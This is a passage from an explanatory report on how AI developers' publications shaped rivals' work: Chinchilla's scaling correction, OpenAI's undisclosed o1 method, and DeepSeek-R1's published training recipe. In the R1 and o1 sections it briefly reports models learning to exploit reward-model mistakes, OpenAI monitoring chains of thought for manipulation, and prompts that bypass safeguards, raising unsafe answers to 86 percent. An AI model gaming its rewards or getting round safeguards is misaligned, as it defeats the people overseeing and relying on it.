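These percentages are rough, because DeepMind's experiments stopped at 16 billion parameters and used the company's own collection of text. But they suggest that Nvidia and Microsoft wasted about two-thirds of Megatron-Turing NLG's training compute by choosing a poor model size.

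OpenAI's publications on scaling laws and GPT-3 therefore helped competitors by giving them reasons to build large models, but misled them into building those models inefficiently. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) names GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 among the models whose size the 2020 rule influenced. OpenAI had made the same mistake with its own money, so there is no reason to think it misled anyone deliberately.

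The rule was probably not the only cause. With Gopher's compute, OpenAI's formulas would have called for a model of more than 400 billion parameters trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens. DeepMind trained a smaller model on more text. It used 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1, which suggests that developers were copying a successful model as well as following a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues mention both influences.

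Publishing the correction let competitors avoid this waste in their next models. The savings in the table are equal to between three and seven months of compute growth at the sixfold yearly rate that Cottier used to date GPT-3. Competitors stood to gain that much time if they would not otherwise have found the mistake, but they might soon have found it themselves, in which case publication accelerated them by less.

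The benefit also grows with the budget, because the two rules diverge more as models get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that switching to DeepMind's rule improves training efficiency by less than a factor of ten across much of the range of compute developers now use. The estimate assumes that developers followed each rule exactly, but Gopher shows that they didn't.

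The paper also gave developers who had been planning ever larger models a reason to spend more effort on collecting and cleaning text. By its main estimate, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and 220 times Gopher's compute.

### Who adopted the correction

The finding came too late for projects already under way. In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), a blog post published that month, gives 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens as the best use of the same compute. PaLM still outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks, because Google had used about five times as much compute to train it. Meta's OPT-175B, released in May, and BigScience's BLOOM,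 released in July, were both about the size of GPT-3.

The change is easiest to see at Meta. In May 2022 it was copying GPT-3's size, but in February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of much smaller models. Porian and colleagues cite LLaMA both as evidence that DeepMind's rule works better than OpenAI's and as an early case of a developer training medium-sized models on even more text than the rule recommends. LLaMA came 11 months after DeepMind's paper, which was enough time to plan and train new models, but the dates alone don't show how much of the change was due to the paper.

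Other developers checked the rule before relying on it. Google's researchers repeated the analysis for PaLM 2, announced in May 2023, and again found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues report that Google also used DeepMind's findings to help choose the sizes of its Gemini models, which followed in December. In January 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own version of the experiments. It also found that size and text should grow roughly together, but that cleaner text favoured larger models trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

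*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) credits DeepMind's paper with starting the general trend towards smaller models trained on more text. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for the 2020 scaling laws, because DeepMind, in correcting those laws, advised developers to change direction and many then did.

### Whether others already knew

Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether one of them had found the same mistake before March 2022 and kept quiet. If OpenAI had, it learned nothing new from DeepMind's paper and lost its advantage over everyone else.

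The discovery would not have required much compute. When Porian and colleagues later reproduced both laws, their basic experiment took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, around one two-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. They already knew what to look for, but any company that could train GPT-3 could have run hundreds of such experiments.

The models that companies announced suggest that most of them did not know a smaller model trained on more data would do better. Nvidia and Microsoft probably would not have trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion tokens if they had known. Google had the same parent company as DeepMind and still trained PaLM on too few tokens for its size, so the PaLM team either had not heard about the finding or heard too late to use it.

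OpenAI is harder to judge. It announced no model larger than GPT-3 in the 22 months between the GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers. It might have discovered that its models were already too large, but it might also have been concentrating on products or not announcing its work.

The correction also went unpublished for 26 months after OpenAI's original paper, while many well-funded researchers were training large models. Either it was harder to notice than its low cost suggests, or those who noticed it didn't want to tell their rivals. DeepMind, which later tightened its publication rules, shared the correction with everyone, so which explanation was right no longer mattered for future models.

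### Errors in DeepMind's formula

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch found a mistake in DeepMind's analysis. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the points in one of the paper's charts. When they fitted the loss formula to these results, they got different constants from DeepMind's.

The printed formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla and its other two methods supported 20. The range of uncertainty was also far too narrow. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify a range that narrow, and had probably done fewer than 500.

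There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the loss from limited text by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Its fitting program had also stopped before finding the best constants, because the researchers had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. They confirmed this after Epoch published its analysis.

The corrected formula also gave about 20 tokens per parameter, so the main finding still held. A developer that had relied on the formula as printed would have trained too small a model. Outsiders could find the error only because DeepMind had published its results in enough detail, and it still took them two years.

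The exact ratio for very large models remains uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that at 10^26 FLOP the best ratio was probably between 4 and 40. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the method of comparing models at fixed compute budgets. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that more flexible statistical methods predict DeepMind's results better than its formula does.

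The idea that model size and training text should grow together is more secure than the exact ratio between them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests what would happen if DeepMind had misstated every model's size by the same proportion. The recommended ratio would change, but it would stay constant as compute grew. Because the ratio is less certain, a laboratory about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars still has good reason to run its own experiments and can gain an advantage by keeping the results private.

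### Why the two laws differed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought OpenAI's main mistake was using the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in every run, however short. In 2024, two groups found that this explained little of the difference between the two teams' results.

Pearce and Song traced most of the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results to the way OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI had left the vocabulary table out of its models' sizes, which made small models look much smaller than they were but would hardly have changed the figures for large ones. The best model size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it did. When Pearce and Song applied OpenAI's way of counting to DeepMind's formula, at the sizes OpenAI had studied, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 for that growth, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with the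 table included and 0.74 without it.

Porian and colleagues worked from the other direction. They reproduced OpenAI's experiments, then corrected one problem at a time until the result matched DeepMind's.

| Change, added to those above it | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None (OpenAI's method) | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
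| Choose the batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.50 |

The first figure is above 0.73 because OpenAI got 0.73 by adjusting its raw result, 0.88, to allow for its large batches. OpenAI had also given every model the same length of warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, so some small models reached their best use of compute before the warm-up had finished. This made them seem to need more text than they did, and the need for text then seemed to grow more slowly with model size than it really did.

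None of these choices was obviously careless. The errors would have mattered much less with larger models, but developers use scaling laws to avoid having to train those. Pearce and Song concluded that the mistake had led developers to use "vast amounts of compute" inefficiently.

### Smaller models, trained for longer

DeepMind's rule minimizes the cost of training, but a developer with many customers also has to pay to run the model. Producing or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run. The smaller model can reach the same loss if the developer trains it on enough extra text.

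By the corrected formula, for example, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30 percent more compute than training Chinchilla. The developer would recover the extra compute once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through the model, and would save compute on every token after that.

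Developers now often far exceed DeepMind's ratio of training tokens to parameters. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 290 per parameter. The figures in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) imply about 860 for Google's Gemma 7B and 890 for its successor, Gemma 2 9B. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B, almost a hundred times DeepMind's ratio. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers expected people to run heavily.

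The reasons for this practice have grown stronger since. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how developers are moving away from the older rule as they use more compute to run models. For example, a model can answer the same question many times, and the best answer is kept. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that for this kind of use, a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter is the better choice even when the compute budget covers both training and answering.

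Developers still need DeepMind's method to make these decisions. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes DeepMind's way of fitting the loss formula as widely used, and the formula applies to any combination of model size and amount of training text. A developer can use it to calculate how much extra training a smaller model needs, then decide whether the savings from running that model are worth the cost of the training.

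## OpenAI's o1, 2024: the result announced, the training method withheld

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company published test scores and two charts showing that o1 got better at mathematics as it used more compute, but it did not explain how to train such a model. Competitors now had evidence that the new approach worked but had to find the method themselves, whereas DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had given them a rule they could apply at once. Within 130 days Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot AI had all announced their own reasoning models.

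### The GPT-4 precedent

OpenAI had already stopped describing in detail how it trained its leading models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed text, then fine-tuned using people's judgements of its answers. None of this would have surprised a competitor. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, the report omits the model's size and training compute, and it gives no further details of the hardware, dataset or training method.

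OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say how much each one counted, so outsiders could not tell whether it would have published more without rivals. It planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

The report's one finding about scaling was that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Competitors learned from this that scaling laws still held for models much larger than GPT-3, but they could not use the result to plan a model because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute.

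### What OpenAI published about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, a blog post published on 12 September 2024, attributes o1's abilities to reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI applied it to the model's chain of thought. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the first one failed. The same day, the company released an early version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users and some API customers.

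The two charts show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy rises with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the compute o1 used while answering in the other. Developers therefore had two ways to use compute to improve results besides making the model larger and training it on more text.

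Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. But OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020 how much the loss would fall with ten times the compute. Competitors could see from the o1 charts that accuracy kept rising, but not how much more compute the next improvement would require.

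The scores were more specific. These are OpenAI's results for the 2024 AIME:

| Model | One attempt per question | Most common answer in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The text of the post gives 12 percent for GPT-4o, a small discrepancy that OpenAI did not explain. o1 got 93 percent, or about 14 of 15 questions, when it made 1,000 attempts at each question and a trained scoring program chose among them.

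A competitor could learn from these figures that running an existing model many times was no substitute for the new training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only four percentage points, whereas o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points with one long attempt.

The improvement was also uneven. OpenAI found that people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some writing tasks. A program can check a mathematics answer or test code, but it cannot reliably judge an essay. The pattern hinted that OpenAI had trained the model on problems whose answers a program could check.

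### What OpenAI hid, and why

OpenAI did not publish the reinforcement learning algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute it used to train o1. Jerry Tworek, who led the research, told a journalist that the company had used a completely new optimization algorithm and a dataset made for the model, but gave no details. ARC Prize, an organization that runs a test of AI reasoning, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the chains of thought it trained on.

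OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, showing them only a summary written by a model. It hoped to monitor the raw text for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating its user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to write what it was "thinking", so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to be polite or to follow company policies. It did not want to show users text without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages.

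The monitoring argument is a good reason to leave the chain of thought unaltered, but a weaker reason to hide it, since a developer can monitor text that users also see. The commercial reason is easier to understand, because competitors could have trained their own models on the raw text. OpenAI later said it suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. Even without the raw text, some researchers asked o1 to write long solutions to hard problems and trained other models on them.

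OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples, which showed anyone trying to copy o1 what its output should look like, though not how to train a model to produce it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, studied eight of them and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to review the reasoning. The chains were longer for harder problems. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where o1 reconsidered a step or tried another approach.

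### What researchers already knew

Most of the ideas behind o1 were public by 2024. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that language models did better at arithmetic and common-sense questions when the examples in the prompt included intermediate steps. They called this chain-of-thought prompting, and it required no further training.

The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a way of training a model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems, a program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the researchers train the model on it, then repeat the process with the improved model. STaR already contained the central idea that a model can learn to reason from problems with known answers, without people writing out every solution.

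For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI published in 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues paid people to judge each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They used the judgements to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps. It was better at picking out correct solutions than a model trained to judge only final answers. OpenAI released the dataset of about 800,000 judgements, and Lightman later worked on o1.

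Researchers had also studied letting models use more compute while answering. Qin and colleagues cite work by Charlie Snell and others, published earlier in 2024, which suggested that doubling this compute could often improve results as much as using a significantly larger model, at a fraction of the cost.

The o1 announcement added evidence that these ideas worked on a leading company's model, and that the gains continued as the company used more computing power. Zelikman and colleagues had tested STaR on a model with 6 billion parameters, which did not show whether such training was worth a large part of a developer's budget. OpenAI's charts gave developers a reason to spend that much.

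OpenAI's researchers also reported that a model trained to improve its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains that people had written. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* quotes their description of this finding. A competitor that believed it could avoid paying mathematicians to write thousands of long solutions.

### The first followers

| Model | Developer | Announced | Days after o1 |
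|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ | Alibaba's Qwen team | By early December 2024 | Fewer than 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | About 100 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |

The blogger morluto gives the same date for the last two models. These lags are much shorter than those after GPT-3, when the first comparable model from another company took almost a year to appear.

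DeepSeek (2024), the first follower, claimed "o1-preview-level performance" for R1-Lite-Preview but had not matched everything OpenAI announced. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the model scored 52.5 percent on the AIME, compared with 44.6 percent for o1-preview, but did worse than o1-preview on graduate-level science questions and some programming and logic tests. OpenAI's September post had already reported 74.4 percent on the AIME for the full o1, the stronger of its two models.

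DeepSeek let users read its model's chain of thought as it appeared, and published a chart of accuracy against the length of reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 21 percent with fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7 percent with more than 100,000. OpenAI's chart had not shown how much reasoning each score took. Ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, competitors could roughly estimate from DeepSeek's chart how much extra reasoning a better score required.

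Counting from the announcement also makes OpenAI's lead look shorter than it was. In a comment on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, one reader complained that people who said DeepSeek had "already matched" o1 were losing track of how much time had passed. OpenAI must have had a working version before September. Rivals had also heard rumours about an OpenAI project called Q* and knew that Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs, was leading work on search there, so some may have begun to respond before 12 September.

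### Were competitors already close?

DeepSeek had probably done some of the work before the announcement, since sixty-nine days is a short time to choose a method, collect problems, train a model and test it. Its researchers had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for DeepSeek-R1, in February 2024. Moonshot announced a mathematics model, k0-math, in November and a second reasoning model in December before releasing Kimi k1.5. That schedule would have been hard to meet for a company new to the subject in September.

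Other groups were interested too. Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Sequoia is an investor and was promoting its own podcast, so this is weak evidence about what any laboratory was doing. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, had better evidence from his own work. His team had trained a model, Tülu 3, using rewards for correct final answers. When they kept training it for longer than was useful, it began writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

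But the short lags don't prove that the followers had nearly finished by September. Naver and Huawei had to train a very large model from scratch to match GPT-3. A company copying o1 could further train a general language model it already had, as DeepSeek did for its full reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). If the additional training takes weeks, a well-equipped company could start after the announcement and still finish within four months.

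The clearest statement that o1 prompted a project comes from academics. Qin and colleagues wrote that they began theirs in response to the announcement, on the day it was made. They were not competing with OpenAI for the lead and said they did not expect to match o1. DeepSeek measured R1-Lite-Preview against o1-preview and published a similar chart, which shows that it used o1 as its standard of comparison, but not that o1 prompted the project. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company explained that it chose reinforcement learning because human examples are expensive and training on them may keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

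Most plausibly, the leading followers already had the algorithms and some early experiments, and put more people and compute into the work because of o1. Reinforcement learning for mathematics had been one of many promising subjects until OpenAI's results set it apart in September 2024. This would explain why four companies announced such models within about two months of each other, though their general models may also have become good enough for the method at around the same time. The evidence doesn't show how much time the announcement saved them. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were active in the area early, a few months is more plausible than a few years.

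### Tree search and step-by-step rewards

Outsiders often guessed that OpenAI's method was more complicated than the methods that later worked. Many thought o1 used tree search, in which the model proposes several possible next steps and a program explores the most promising ones, going back when a path fails. To decide which steps are promising, the program needs something like the process reward model that OpenAI had described in 2023.

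This was a reasonable guess. In *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), a forum discussion that began on the day of the announcement, Jason Rute compared o1 to theorem-proving systems, which combine search with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's post also described using a trained scoring program to choose among as many as 1,000 attempts. The second chart suggested that OpenAI could set how much compute o1 used for an answer, as a developer can with a search program.

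Qin and colleagues tried tree search first. They built trees of possible reasoning steps, scored each step with a reward model, and turned the trees into long written solutions that included the wrong steps. Fixed search rules limited when the model could go back and reconsider, so the team next let the model choose its own actions. The trees still contained many useless steps, and the resulting text was sometimes illogical. The team then had two models debate each solution, and also tried recording how people solve problems from start to finish.

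By 8 October, 26 days after the announcement, they had trained a model on 327 such solutions. It scored about eight percentage points higher on a standard mathematics test than a model trained only on direct solutions. They had reproduced some of the style of o1's reasoning, but they did so by training on prepared examples instead of by reinforcement learning. They presented their explanation of o1 as a hypothesis.

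*Scaling of Search and Learning*, a plan for reproducing o1 released in December 2024, treats search as one of four main components and recommends rewarding the model frequently as it reasons. It also warns that a model trained to imitate o1's answers cannot get much better than o1.

DeepSeek tried process rewards and tree search early in developing R1 and gave up on both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes its reasons. With process rewards, the researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether a step was correct. Their model also learned to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so they would have had to keep retraining the reward model. Tree search needed a second model to estimate which unfinished solutions were promising, and the researchers could not train one well enough for the search to keep improving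 the system. Moonshot also built Kimi k1.5 without tree search.

OpenAI could have spared these groups some of this work by publishing its method. The time they lost is harder to estimate because DeepSeek did not date its failed attempts. If they came after September 2024, not having OpenAI's method probably delayed DeepSeek by some weeks or months, but if they came earlier, DeepSeek was already working on reasoning before o1. OpenAI's secrecy delayed outside researchers by at most about four months, because DeepSeek then published a method that worked.

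OpenAI's earlier openness may have contributed to the wrong guesses. In 2023 it had shown that step-by-step judgements were useful and had published data for training on them, which gave researchers a reason to try them and the means to do so. Lambert thought OpenAI had also presented o1 in a way that made people believe it used search. He believed this himself at first, and described o1 as a model that was trained with process rewards and searched one step ahead.

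In early December, still with no new information from OpenAI about the method, he changed his mind. He showed in Interconnects that OpenAI could have made the second chart without any search, by having o1 answer each problem many times, sorting the answers by length, and plotting the average accuracy for each length. He now thought that OpenAI had mainly used large-scale reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check. This was close to the method DeepSeek published the following month.

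Tree search did help in at least one later project. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that adding it to the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average of 62.95 percent on mathematics tests after 50 additional training steps, while continuing with ordinary training gave 61.78 percent after 325 steps. But the model was descended from one that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which nobody trying to copy o1 had in the autumn of 2024.

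## DeepSeek-R1, 2025: a reasoning-training method published in full

On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had shown competitors only that reasoning training worked. DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained R1, and put the model's weights online under a licence that lets anyone use or change them.

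### One training step

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model with 671 billion parameters. It gave R1-Zero no worked solutions and instructed it only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of markers.

At each step, the training program gives the model a question with a known answer, has it write several solutions, and scores them by fixed rules. To score accuracy, the program compares the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, runs the code against a set of tests. It also scores whether the model used the markers correctly, and the two scores count equally.

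Next, DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each solution with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the score of solution i, G is the number of solutions, and std is the standard deviation of their scores. The result, A_i, is called the advantage. Suppose the model writes four solutions and can earn one point for accuracy and one for format:

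| Solution | Correct answer | Correct format | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 | +0.90 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 2 | +0.90 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | −0.30 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −1.51 |

The mean score is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The program adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write solutions like the first two, slightly less likely to write the third, and much less likely to write the fourth. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

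GRPO also limits how far the model can change. Once a good solution has become more likely by a set factor, raising its probability further in that step doesn't count toward the training objective. There is a small penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well each solution will score. This is hard to predict partway through a long chain of thought, because the model may later revise its approach. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit was that it needed less computation and was easier to use.

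DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model learned from 16 of its own solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions.

### From R1-Zero to R1

During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions also grew much longer. Words that suggest reconsidering, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common as at the start.

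*DeepSeek-R1* describes the model as learning on its own to check its work. But "wait", a word that signals this checking, became frequent only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to about 65,000 tokens. Accuracy and solution length both jumped at that point, so some of the change came from the higher limit.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it in four stages:

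1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It used GRPO again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write solutions to many problems, kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

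In the last stage, DeepSeek had to use neural networks to judge helpfulness, since no rule can do that. The model learned to exploit the networks' mistakes if it trained on their rewards for long, so DeepSeek used these rewards for only the final 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, similarly explains that reasoning skills are fragile at first, so DeepSeek added the less reliable rewards only after building those skills.

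| Test | What it involves | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

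DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so the o1 scores are the ones OpenAI reported for the version it released in December 2024. R1 matched o1 on problems whose answers a program can check, but it answered far fewer factual questions correctly. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems could not have been in either model's training data, R1 solved 75 percent and o1 solved 80 percent.

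### Smaller models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train six smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had already released. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. DeepSeek trained the smaller models with only a few passes through the examples and no reinforcement learning.

| Distilled model | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
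|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% |

Even the smallest of them did three times as well as GPT-4o, which had scored 9.3 percent.

DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could learn to reason without distillation from a larger one. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47 percent on the AIME, well below the 72.6 percent that a model of the same size reached through distillation. Two even smaller models that DeepSeek had tried early in the project had not improved on the AIME at all. A group without a large model of its own therefore gained more from R1's outputs than from the method that produced R1.

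### What the *Nature* version added

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Developers of leading models rarely submit their work to outside reviewers. Gibney reports in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to say more about its training data and the model's safety, and to describe the model in less human terms. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand".

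The new version also gave the cost of the training for the first time:

| Stage | Hours on one H800 chip | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Newspapers widely reported the total as the price of R1, but it covers only the reasoning training, at an assumed rental price. It leaves out most of what a competitor would have to pay for, including salaries, the earlier experiments on a smaller model and the failed attempts at tree search. Above all, it excludes the base model, on which DeepSeek had spent about $6 million, according to Briefly's *secrets of deepseek ai model revealed in landmark paper*. On these figures, the reasoning training was less than 5 percent of the combined cost.

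The low figure still matters to a company that already has a good base model. Such a company could use DeepSeek's published method to add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars. A group without a base model could start from V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024.

The disclosure was not quite complete. DeepSeek published the settings for each stage, the prompts, and the number and kinds of training problems, but the code it listed was for running the model, not training it. In the revised preprint, DeepSeek also promises to release the training data, but "xxx" appears where the web address should be.

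### DeepSeek's reasons for publishing

DeepSeek wrote that it released the weights to promote "the development of the open-source community and industry ecosystem". It said it released the smaller models because they need less energy and cheaper computers, which would help people in poorer communities, and because researchers could use them to study how long chains of thought work. It described its failed experiments so that others could learn from them and listed the findings it thought would help people reproduce its results.

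A company like DeepSeek, trying to catch up with better-known rivals, has good commercial reasons to release its work for free, since free models attract users, researchers and attention. R1 did attract attention, and technology shares fell sharply a week after its release. But DeepSeek's papers don't discuss such motives, so any estimate of how much they mattered is a guess.

DeepSeek acknowledged that anyone with the weights can train the model further to remove its safeguards, or run it without the filters that DeepSeek uses in its own service. In DeepSeek's tests, prompts designed to get around the safeguards raised the share of unsafe answers from 25 to 86 percent. With the filters on, those prompts produced unsafe answers only 4 percent of the time, mainly because the system refused to answer. DeepSeek advised others to add similar filters but could not make them do so.

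### Who reproduced the method

Other researchers were using the method within weeks. By April 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models from at least five outside projects.

| Project | Starting model | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Mathematics |
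| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion) | Mathematics |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | Mathematics |
| Code-R1 | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Programming |
| DeepCoder | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen (14 billion) | Programming |

Researchers now call reinforcement learning without worked examples "zero" training, after R1-Zero. Several of these projects took their names from DeepSeek's models, and DeepCoder built directly on one of those models. DeepSeek also lists work by Hugging Face among the projects that R1 inspired. This is better evidence of influence than there is for most of the earlier disclosures, though it concerns researchers outside the leading companies.

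*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of what DeepSeek had left out. Released in March, two months after R1, it provided an open-source training system, including the algorithm, software and dataset. Its main change to GRPO was to allow larger increases in a solution's probability than decreases, which helps the model keep trying different approaches. Many later projects adopted this change.

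These projects reproduced the training method on small models but did not recreate R1 itself. Recreating the full model would have been expensive and pointless, since anyone could download it.

It is harder to say how much sooner the recipe became public because DeepSeek published it. If DeepSeek had kept R1's method secret, outside researchers would still have had the earlier GRPO paper and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. They would probably have worked out a similar method within months, but they would not have had a model as good as R1 to download.

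### From a recipe to a scaling law

DeepSeek showed how to do reasoning training but, like OpenAI with o1, did not show how much a model would improve with ten times the compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, October 2025) was the first large published study of that question. The study, done mainly at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, nearly three times what DeepSeek reported for R1, on newer and faster chips.

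They measured the share of unfamiliar problems that a model solved and fitted this formula:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

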